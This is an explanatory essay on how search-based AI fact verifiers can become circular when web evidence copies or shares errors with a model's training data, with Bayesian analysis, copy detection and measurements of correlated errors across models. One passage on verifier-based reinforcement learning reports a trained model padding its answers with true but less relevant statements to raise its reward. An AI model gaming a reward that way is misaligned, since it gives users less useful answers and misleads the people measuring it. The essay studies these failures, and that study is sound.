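# Circularity when AI verifiers check claims against a web that resembles their training data

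## How a search-based AI verifier works and where circularity can enter

A search-based AI verifier judges whether a claim is true by using a language model together with a web search tool. The model learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, called the pretraining corpus. Most of that corpus comes from the web, as does the evidence that the search tool returns, so verification can become circular. A page that agrees with a claim may be evidence independent of the model, or it may repeat an error that the model learned from the same page, from a copy of it, or from other people who made the same mistake.

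### From an answer to a verdict

*FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a search-based verifier and uses it to check a language model's answer to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The model answered that Jupiter is less dense, at 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre against Saturn's 0.69, because Saturn has a larger share of solid material. Both figures are correct, but they contradict the model's claim that Jupiter is less dense.

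FactSearch first prompts a language model to split the reply into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. The model produces five, and the first is "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn". It then writes two search queries for each claim. Fang and Mackenzie chose two because a single query is more prone to confirmation bias, where the search mainly returns pages that agree with the claim.

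The next step is retrieval, which means finding documents when a question is asked and placing them in the model's input. The queries go to SearXNG, an open-source program on the operator's own machine, which passes them to five search engines and collects the results. These results depend on each engine's index (the collection of documents it can return) and on how the engine ranks them. FactSearch keeps short extracts, or snippets. In the last step, the model receives the claim with its snippets, labels it factual or not factual, and gives a short explanation. The claim about Jupiter fails. Three of the five claims pass, so the reply scores 60%. Google DeepMind's SAFE, an earlier system from 2024, followed the same general outline.

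FactSearch judges from snippets, but many search agents also open pages. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), each search listed five results with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any result and read up to 6,000 characters of its text, over at most 20 rounds. Agents often didn't open the decisive page, even when the experimenters had put it at the top of the list. A verdict therefore rests on a small amount of text from the web, and which text that is depends heavily on the model's own queries and choices.

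Weighing sources is the least developed step. When sources conflict, FactSearch tends to label the claim not factual. Fang and Mackenzie leave scoring sources by reliability to future work, and they describe no step that compares where the snippets came from, even though five engines can return the same page or five copies of it.

### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use is the one above, where somebody has an answer and wants to know which parts to trust. A simpler method would be to ask the model to check itself without search. An answer that a model gives from training alone is a closed-book answer, and a self-check is a closed-book verdict on one. On a test set of 50 questions with answers, Fang and Mackenzie report that FactSearch running on GPT-4 labelled 91.1% of claims correctly, against 77.3% for a self-check without worked examples and 79.8% for one with three. Half of the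 whole answers that the self-check without examples passed as error-free contained an error. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the self-check results come from a 2023 paper and one of FactSearch's figures, a recall of 82.69% on whole answers, cannot come from a single pass over 50 of them. Still, the gap between checking with and without search is wide.

Researchers also use verifiers' verdicts to compare models, so errors in the verdicts can distort the comparison. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a checker that extracts claims, searches Google and has a language model decide whether the results support each claim. Across six sets of questions, VeriScore found support for 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 55.0% of those made by DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning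 counterpart.

The most consequential use is in training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively. Without the relevance term, the model learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. With λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%.

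The trained model was Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger model from the same family, Llama-3.3-70B, extracted and judged the claims. For the final test, the researchers switched to the original VeriScore models, partly to show that the trained model had not just adapted to one checker. But the verifier's published name indicates that it also derives from Llama 3. No human checked the results, which the researchers list as a limitation.

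Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models with a harsher reward: 0 if the verifier, a larger Qwen3 model, finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 1 otherwise. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%. Two features of the design bear on circularity. First, the reward penalizes only contradictions, so an answer can earn full reward despite an error that every retrieved page shares or that no page mentions. Second, the researchers found their evidence pages by searching with a reference response from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI models, so a language model's answer shaped the evidence used to judge other language models' answers.

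*Only Say What You Know* (2026) later uses both rewards as its representative reinforcement-learning baselines. Other designs place the outside check elsewhere. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains the verifier itself, with three verdicts (support, refute, not enough information) and a separate reward for retrieving the right evidence, so that a lucky guess receives less reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops web search from the reward because of its cost. It scores answers against knowledge the starting model has already demonstrated and uses retrieval only in the final evaluation.

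In these training set-ups, the supervisor and the model it supervises often come from the same family and learned from similar text. They are therefore liable to make correlated errors, meaning that they get the same questions wrong, or give the same wrong answer, more often than chance predicts. Web search is supposed to supply information the supervisor lacks. If the pages contain the same error, the reward strengthens it each time the question comes up in training.

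### Four ways the circle can close

Two pieces of evidence about a claim are independent if, given whether the claim is true, the chance that one is wrong does not depend on whether the other is wrong. Two surveyors who measure a hill with separate instruments come close to this, but a clerk who copies a surveyor's figure also copies any error in it. The usual measure of a piece of evidence's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Once someone has the surveyor's figure, the clerk's copy has a likelihood ratio of one, because it would look the same whether the claim was true or false.

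A retrieved page can turn out to be the clerk's copy in at least four ways. The examples are invented.

A page the verifier retrieves may also have been in the language model's pretraining corpus, in which case an error on that page can produce both a false claim and its confirmation. For example, a local-history site might say a footbridge opened in 1894 because a typist swapped two digits of 1849. A language model learns the date from that page and later answers 1894. The verifier searches, gets the same page as its top result and labels the answer factual.

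A web page and a model may also repeat the same human misconception without having any document in common. Suppose most people in some country believe that the composer of the national anthem died poor, while probate records show that he died rich. The model's training data contains thousands of retellings of the popular story. A blogger who grew up with the story then repeats it in a new post. Her post is too recent to have been in the training data, but it contains the same error as the model's answer because both derive from the popular story.

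In other cases, a language model wrote the page that the verifier retrieves. For example, a travel site uses a model to generate descriptions of 4,000 villages, and the model invents a Tuesday market for one of them. A visitor asks a chatbot that runs on the same model when the market is held, and it answers Tuesday. The visitor then checks the answer with a verifier, which finds the travel site. If the verifier also runs on that model, the page is a self-authored reference, meaning a retrieved document written by the same model that reads it.

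Finally, many pages may repeat a claim from a single root source, the document or observation where the claim originated. Suppose a press release announces 1,200 jobs at a new plant when the planned number is 120, and nine news sites reprint it. The verifier retrieves ten snippets that agree, but the nine reprints add no evidence. This can mislead the verifier even if its model learned nothing about the plant in training.

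An unsupported claim can also end up being cited to copies of itself. For example, an editor adds an unsupported date to an online encyclopedia, a journalist copies the date without naming the encyclopedia, and another editor then cites the journalist's article in support of it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in his webcomic xkcd in 2011, well before language models were widely used to write or check text.

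No single filter catches all of these cases. If a verifier ignored every page older than the end of the model's training, it would exclude the footbridge page but not a later copy of it. This filter would not help with the blogger, and it would probably raise the share of machine-written pages in the results, since most of those are recent. Comparing the wording of pages would catch the reprinted press release but miss a journalist's rewrite of it.

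### Recall errors and source errors

In all four examples the retrieved text is wrong. A model makes a source error when it accurately reproduces wrong training text. It makes a recall error when the training text was right but the model failed to learn or reproduce the fact. The harm from overlap between the training corpus and the search results depends on which kind of error the verifier is checking. Retrieving a page that the model trained on can correct a recall error, because the page contains the right answer, but it will confirm a source error.

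*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) classified models' errors by searching training corpora for the relevant facts. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the corpus commonly contained the right one, which suggests that the models failed to recall it. But when models asked for Python programs imported packages that are not in the public package index, the corpora often contained those false names. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 such names appear in C4, a public collection of web text used as a stand-in for Meta's undisclosed training data. For OLMo, whose training data is open, 28 of 73 appear in the model's actual training corpus.

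Many of these package names were also correct where they first appeared, for example as the name of a file in someone's own project or of a package since withdrawn. They were wrong only when used elsewhere, so these cases fit the definition of a source error only loosely. Ravichander and colleagues also allow for errors where the corpus contains neither the right fact nor the wrong one, and for cases where it contains both.

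The models in that work date from 2023 and 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the word before the answer, or that passage followed by a direct question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet under ordinary questioning they failed on roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and on 11–12% with it. They failed most often on facts from little-read pages. This suggests that even a search that only returned the same Wikipedia page would correct many errors. But the test treats Wikipedia as correct, so it counts an answer as right when the model repeats a Wikipedia error. It therefore cannot show how common source errors are.

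Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on error-free text will still make some recall errors, under conditions that ordinary pretraining roughly meets. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They treat errors copied from the training text as a separate factor and note that later training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions. A model corrected in this way could answer correctly on its own but repeat the misconception after finding it in a search.

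A recall error can also become a source error. One model made up the market day, and once the travel site published it, it was a source error for every later reader, human or machine. The same thing happens more slowly through training. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, the rare cases in the original data disappear first and the output grows narrower and less accurate, a process they called model collapse.

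Circularity can arise during search without anyone training a new model. A search engine only has to index an inaccurate page and rank it high enough for the verifier to retrieve it. This can happen even if the verifier's training data was clean and its training ended before anyone wrote the page.

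## When agreement between a model and a web page counts as evidence

When a verifier finds a web page that agrees with a model's answer, the agreement may be strong evidence, weak evidence, or no evidence that the answer is right. We can use probability theory to calculate how strong the evidence is if we first specify how the page and the model each got the answer.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds of 4:1 on a claim mean that it is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

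odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)

Here H is the claim, ¬H is its denial, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. With two pieces of evidence, A and B, multiplying both ratios gives the right answer if A and B are conditionally independent, which means that

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H)

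and that the same equation holds with ¬H in place of H.

The condition holds the truth of the claim fixed because reliable sources often agree even when they are independent. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times out of six will reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, whether or not one copies the other. Frequent agreement is therefore a poor sign of dependence, much weaker than frequent agreement on wrong answers.

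### Three pages that agree

A claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks it has prior odds of 1:1. If a web page on the subject would contain the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, finding it on one such page has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 4:1. Finding it on three independent pages multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, which gives 64:1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the three pages are copies of one page, the odds stay at 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

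A verifier usually can't tell which of these situations it is in. If there is an even chance of either, then

P(all three pages contain the claim | true) = ½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.656

P(all three pages contain the claim | false) = ½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.2 = 0.104

The odds are about 6.3:1, a probability of 86%, which is far closer to the result for copies than to that for independent pages. Three independent pages all contain the same error only 8 times in 1,000, compared with 200 times in 1,000 for three copies. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the odds from 64:1 to about 20:1.

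With an even chance of copying, the odds peak when three pages contain the claim and then fall, to about 4.5:1 at ten pages. Ten independent pages with these error rates would all contain a true claim only 11% of the time, so if all ten contain it, they probably copied. A verifier that scored a claim by counting supporting snippets would keep raising the score after three pages, when it should lower it.

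### A model and the page it learned from

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general case for people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a layperson who wonders whether to count the followers as extra support. Let X stand for the guru's belief in a claim and Y for a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for the two together splits into two factors:

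[P(X | H) / P(X | ¬H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and ¬H)]

The left-hand factor is the evidential weight of the guru's opinion alone, and the right-hand factor is what the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and the follower adds nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Goldman then shows that the follower doesn't have to be blind. The follower might adopt the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%. As long as that percentage is the same whether the guru is right or wrong, the right-hand factor is still 1. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

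A language model that learned an answer from a single document can be in the same position. Suppose that the questions are yes/no questions, that the root source is right 90% of the time, and that the model reproduces the root's answer 80% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite one. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Root source | Model's memory of it | Questions | Closed-book answer | Answer after reading the root |
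|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 720 | Right | Right |
| Right | Mistaken | 180 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Correct | 80 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Mistaken | 20 | Right, by luck | Wrong |

The model's closed-book accuracy is 74%, and it rises to 90% if the model reads the root source and adopts what it finds there. Reading the source corrects 180 recall errors, leaves 80 errors that come from the source itself, and makes 20 answers wrong that had been right by luck.

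The model and the page agree on 800 questions and are right on 720 of them, or 90%. But the page is right on 90% of all the questions, so the model's agreement adds no evidence. Disagreement is equally uninformative, because the page is right on 180 of the 200 questions where they differ, which is also 90%.

If the model had reached its 74% accuracy independently of the page, the two would agree on 692 questions and be right on 666 of them, or about 96%. They would disagree on the other 308, where the page would be right only 76% of the time, so disagreement would be a useful warning. A verifier that assumes independence when the page is the model's source therefore estimates its error rate at 4% when it is 10%.

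Barnett describes a case with the same structure. In a logic exam, a student named Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers are right more often than not, and nobody can predict them with certainty from hers. But they add no evidence for someone who has already seen Beth's paper, because they differ from hers only by the roll of a die. Beth's paper is still useful to someone who has seen only Chad's, because his is an imperfect copy of it. A search that returns the root source is useful to the model for the same reason.

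Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, which *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarizes. Someone tries to confirm a memory by picturing a timetable, but nothing outside his memory can test whether the picture is correct. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. The comparison almost exactly fits a model that checks its own claim without searching. It fits less well when a search returns the root source, because a second copy of the newspaper does show whether the reader remembers the headline correctly. That check is useful for a model that misremembers a fifth of what it has read.

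The example assumes that the model reproduces the root equally often whether the root is right or wrong, which may not hold. If other training documents contradict a mistaken root, the model may reproduce it less often. Suppose it reproduces a right root 80% of the time and a wrong one only 50%. Agreement then raises the probability that the root is right from 90% to 93.5%. But the model could reproduce a memorable myth more often than a right root. If it reproduces a wrong root 95% of the time and a right one still 80%, agreement lowers the probability from 90% to about 88%.

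The other assumption, that the model draws on a single source, matters more. Suppose the model was trained on three independent sources, each right 90% of the time, and always gives their majority answer. The verifier retrieves one of the three. If the page and the model agree, the answer is right about 98% of the time, even though the page was in the training data. If they disagree, the verifier should trust the model, which is right in nine out of ten such cases. The model is useful here because its answer also reflects the two sources the verifier didn't retrieve. Barnett makes a similar point about a student who adopts the majority answer of three friends. Her opinion adds nothing for someone who already knows all three friends' answers, but it may add a good deal for someone who knows only one.

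Overlap between the training data and the search results makes agreement worthless as evidence only when the model learned the claim solely from the overlapping page or the source that page drew on. That is probably more common for the date of a footbridge than for the boiling point of water.

### The effective number of sources

Most sets of sources lie somewhere between full copying and full independence. Statisticians have a shortcut for this middle ground. Suppose that n sources each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the n estimates then gives only as much precision as averaging this many independent ones:

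n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Ten sources with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred count as 1.98, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding sources, since ten sources at ρ = 0.1 count as 5.3.

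Real sources rarely meet the assumptions. Some are much more accurate than others, and a local newspaper and its sister paper share more errors with each other than either shares with a land registry. The correlation must also be measured between the sources' errors, with the truth held fixed, because measuring it between their answers would penalize sources for both being right.

The formula is also a poor guide to confidence in yes/no claims. In the three-page example, an even chance of copying produces a correlation of 0.5 between any two pages. The formula counts ten such pages as 1.8 independent pages, which suggests odds of 4 to the power 1.8, or about 12:1. The correct odds, as above, are 4.5:1. The formula uses only the correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often the ten pages are all wrong at once. The formula does show how quickly extra sources lose their value,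 but using it still requires measuring ρ for real models and pages by comparing their wrong answers.

### When a follower does add weight

Goldman's proof is sound for followers who really are non-discriminating, but the later literature disputes how often followers fit that description. *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects the general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, argues that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of going by how many people agree. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) explains Coady's reasoning with a weather forecast. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know nothing about meteorology but still know which forecasters have a good record, so their agreement is evidence about the forecaster and, indirectly, about the weather.

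A small calculation shows when Coady's point holds. Suppose a blog is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time. It publishes a claim that started at even odds, which makes the claim 70% likely. An editor at another site can't check the claim but has some ability to tell good blogs from worthless ones. She reprints 90% of what good blogs publish and 30% of what worthless ones do. If she reprints this claim, its probability rises to 80%, though she has looked at no evidence about the claim itself. But if the reader had already known that the blog was good, the claim would have been 90% likely both before and after the reprint.

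Barnett explains the difference in terms of what an observer could have predicted. An opinion adds nothing if the observer could already be certain of it from the opinions in hand. If Chad vets Beth's reliability before he copies her, an observer who doesn't know how the vetting turned out learns something from the copying, but one who already knows that Beth passed does not. Even if Chad fell ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would count for just as much, because the evidence comes from his vetting.

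Barnett developed this account in reply to Jennifer Lackey, who had argued in 2013 that no principle about dependent beliefs is needed once one separates critical followers from people who merely repeat what they are told. His answer is persuasive and applies fairly directly to web pages. A newspaper that discards most press releases gives a little evidence when it prints one, because it might have declined, while a site that republishes every release automatically gives none. But even the newspaper has mostly vetted the sender rather than the claim. If a trustworthy company types 1,200 jobs instead of 120, its good reputation makes the newspaper more likely to print the mistake.

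When the history of the pages is unknown, it seems safer not to assume they are independent, given how much a 10% chance of copying weakens the evidence in the three-page example. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that independence is a reasonable default, so a layperson may count experts until there is a reason not to. Goldman disagreed because two people who work in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party, even when neither has influenced the other. He also notes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

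Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that when nobody knows whether the instruments work, two results from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than one result from each of two instruments. This is an exception to scientists' general preference for varied evidence. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise gives random readings, 30% of them positive. Two positive readings from one such instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, while one positive reading from each of two has a ratio of about 1.9. The repeated result is evidence that the instrument isn't just producing noise, which can outweigh the benefit of variety. If the chance of reliability is 50%, using two instruments gives the higher ratio, roughly 19 compared with 12.

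A second reading from the same instrument measures the fact again, and it could expose a fault by differing from the first. A copied web page only repeats the claim, so the value of a second reading is not a reason to count repeated pages. Asking a model the same question several times is more like taking a second reading. Steady answers suggest that the model isn't guessing, but they don't show whether its training text was right.

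### Finding copies from shared mistakes

To discount copies, a verifier first has to find them, and many sites copy without credit. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) developed a method for inferring copying from the data alone, using shared mistakes as evidence. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree when they are right but seldom make the same mistake.

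In one example of the problem, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. One source is right about all five people. Another has several errors, and two more sources copied from it and added a few errors of their own. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The copying is detectable because the three related sources share false entries, whereas the two unrelated ones share only true entries.

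In the basic model, an independent source gives a wrong value with probability ε, each of n possible wrong values is equally likely, and a copier takes each value from the original with probability c. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. For a copier and its original, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used on real data (ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), these probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by 400. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

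The method is also circular, because recognizing a mistake requires knowing the truth, and finding the truth requires knowing who copied. The algorithm alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copied until both estimates stop changing.

The real data came from AbeBooks, where 877 online bookstores listed authors for 1,263 computer-science books. Dong and colleagues checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the names on the cover. Taking the most common author list was right for 71%. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83%, and the fullest version, which also weighted stores by estimated accuracy and gave partial credit for similar lists, reached 89%. The ten stores that others copied most were not a reliable reference, since a simple vote among them got only 58% right.

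Scoring sources for reliability, as Fang and Mackenzie propose for FactSearch, could make a verifier less accurate if the scoring ignores copying. Copies agree with each other, so the algorithm treats them as accurate and gives them more weight. In simulations where 80% of sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a plain vote, but on the bookstore data it did better than the vote, at 79%.

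The method doesn't transfer easily to a verifier with ten snippets about one claim. It detects copying from patterns across many items, and the bookstore analysis compared only pairs of stores with at least ten books in common. A verifier would have to open the pages and compare their other details, including errors unrelated to the claim. Copiers that add their own noise are also hard to detect. In a simulated attack on 25 other sources, 1,000 sources that copied one falsifier completely couldn't overturn any true values, but six were enough when the copiers filled in half of their values at random.

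Popular misconceptions cause a different problem, because the figure of 400 depends on errors spreading evenly over 100 wrong answers. If half of all errors fall on one popular wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 16. Dong and colleagues recognize that a common false value is weak evidence of copying, and they extend the model to allow for it. But two sites can share a misconception without copying, so a verifier that found no copying and counted both at full weight would still give their agreement too much weight. Whether language models discount even obvious copies is an empirical question.

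### Tracing a page back to the fact

When there are too few shared items to compare, the remaining option is to ask how the page got its content. Goldman describes two kinds of causal route that make a second opinion useful as evidence. The route can bypass the earlier source entirely, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. Or it can run partly through the earlier source but include a real check, as when a scientist hears a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague never considered and finds that they fail. Either way, the second person had a chance to avoid any error the first one made.

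This suggests checking whether a web page's information traces back to the fact through a measurement, a record or a witness, without passing through the original source of the model's answer. If it does, the page's agreement with the model adds weight to the claim. If the page relies entirely on that source, it may correct the model's memory but will usually repeat the source's mistakes.

Passing the causal test doesn't guarantee full independence, because separate observers can share a faulty method. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Each of them has looked at the chicken, and none has copied another. But if they never misapply the method, they all misjudge the same chickens, so their combined verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. Ten weather stations whose thermometers are miscalibrated in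 the same way would also pass the test, yet all report the same error.

An official register is usually a good source to check a model against, though it depends on the entry. The registrar's own act brings a company into legal existence, so the register records that date directly. But if the registry simply records the description of the business that the company filed, and the model learned the same description from the company's website, both come from the company. If the model trained on the register itself, its agreement adds no evidence beyond the register. This matters little where the register is nearly always right, since reading it settles the question whatever the model's answer.

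A news report published after the model's training ended can't have been in the training data, but its content may be much older than its date. A reporter who counts the jobs in the planning application for a new plant is using an independent source. A reporter who rewrites the press release isn't, and neither is a feature writer who takes a footbridge's opening date from the local-history site that misled the model. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines as examples of false information on the web. A filter that checked only dates would have treated both as fresh news.

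Encyclopedia articles mostly fail the test because their editors work from other publications. They are also likely to have been in the training data, so they can help correct recall errors but are weak independent confirmation. An editor who compares two accounts and rejects one has done the checking that Goldman's second route requires, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether this happened. The citation is more useful because, if it leads to a parish record or a survey, the verifier can apply the test to that document. In a case of citogenesis, however, it leads back to the encyclopedia.

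A content farm is a site that produces cheap articles in bulk to attract search traffic. Its writers, human or machine, ordinarily have no direct access to the facts they report. They work from pages that already rank well or from a language model's memory, so a model's agreement with one such page, or with a dozen, ordinarily isn't evidence that a claim is true. Such a page can still provide some evidence if it copied a good source that has since disappeared and that neither the model nor the verifier has seen. But the verifier would need to know what the page copied, and content farms seldom give their sources.

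## Comparisons of models' wrong answers and of popular misconceptions

The value of a second model's agreement depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Researchers have mostly measured this with multiple-choice tests. They count how often both models chose the same wrong option on the questions that both missed. They leave out the other questions because reliable models also agree when both are right.

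### How often two models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made this count for pairs of models in two public collections of test results. The collection from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The collection from Stanford's HELM project covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so two models that choose evenly and independently among them match one time in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 0.127.

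When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face data, more than three times the chance rate, and 60% of the time on HELM, a little under twice the chance rate. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Across all pairs, being from the same company raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two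 average ones. Switching to a strong verifier from a rival company may therefore remove less shared error than hoped.

The same researchers tested how shared errors affect a judge that works from memory. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

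The rate at which two models match when both are wrong doesn't measure how often they err on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model repeats the first one's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 6.7% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 12. If the models match 60% of the time when both are wrong, as in HELM, instead of one time in three, the ratio drops to 6.7. If the second model also misses half of the questions that the first one misses, it drops to 2.9. A verifier's agreement would then have about a quarter of the likelihood ratio that independence suggests.

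### Wrong options that attract everyone

Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, but the chance rate of one in three assumes they are all equally tempting. The hottest planet is Venus, but people who get this wrong mostly say Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun. If 80% of wrong answers are Mercury and two other options get 10% each, two models that both err, independently of each other, will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. If every HELM question had one wrong option that drew three-quarters of the wrong answers, the expected match rate would be 59% even for models with no special connection, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found.

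The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Whatever their cause, these shared errors make voting less reliable. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

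An option's position can account for part of its attraction. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited agreement as a sign of confidence, mainly by asking models the same questions 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. In a smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. Ding calculated the chance rate by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any general tendency to choose a particular letter. This tendency matters because two models from the GPT-4.1 family chose D only about 15% of the time, even when Ding reordered the options.

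| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of at least that many matches by chance. The Opus result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 12 questions, one extra match would move the rate by 8 points. All three rows use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Shuffling can't correct for the Mercury problem because it breaks the link between an answer and its question.

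Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a baseline that does take account of the question. They had 38 models answer ten sets of questions, with five attempts at each question, and compared every attempt by one model with every attempt by the other. Their observed rate is the share of comparisons in which both attempts give the same wrong answer, out of all those in which at least one is wrong. For the expected rate, they multiply two probabilities. One is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors fall independently. The other is how often two wrong answers from the remaining 36 models coincide on the same question. The corrected score is then

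κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means no more shared error than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

The models still shared errors after the correction. Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by how much structure their writing had in common. They estimated this by compressing replies to unrelated open-ended prompts and discounting the effect of character frequencies. Average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When they sorted the pairs by similarity of meaning instead, the averages were nearly equal (0.141 and 0.139). The structural measure may therefore help in choosing a verifier that errs differently from the model it checks, although they haven't tested whether doing so improves a system's results.

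Some of the remaining κ may only reflect hard questions. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so if both models fail on the same difficult tenth of a test, their joint failures exceed the expected number even if their errors have no common source. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer.

A question-specific baseline is suited to testing whether two models are unusually alike, but not to deciding how much their agreement supports a claim. If two models answer Mercury and the other 36 do too, the pair is not unusually alike, but the second model's answer still adds little evidence to the first's. The uncorrected agreement rate is therefore closer to what matters for a verifier.

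### Where shared errors come from

Shared wrong answers would be direct evidence of circularity if they came from shared training text. Several other causes also produce them, with different consequences for a verifier that searches the web.

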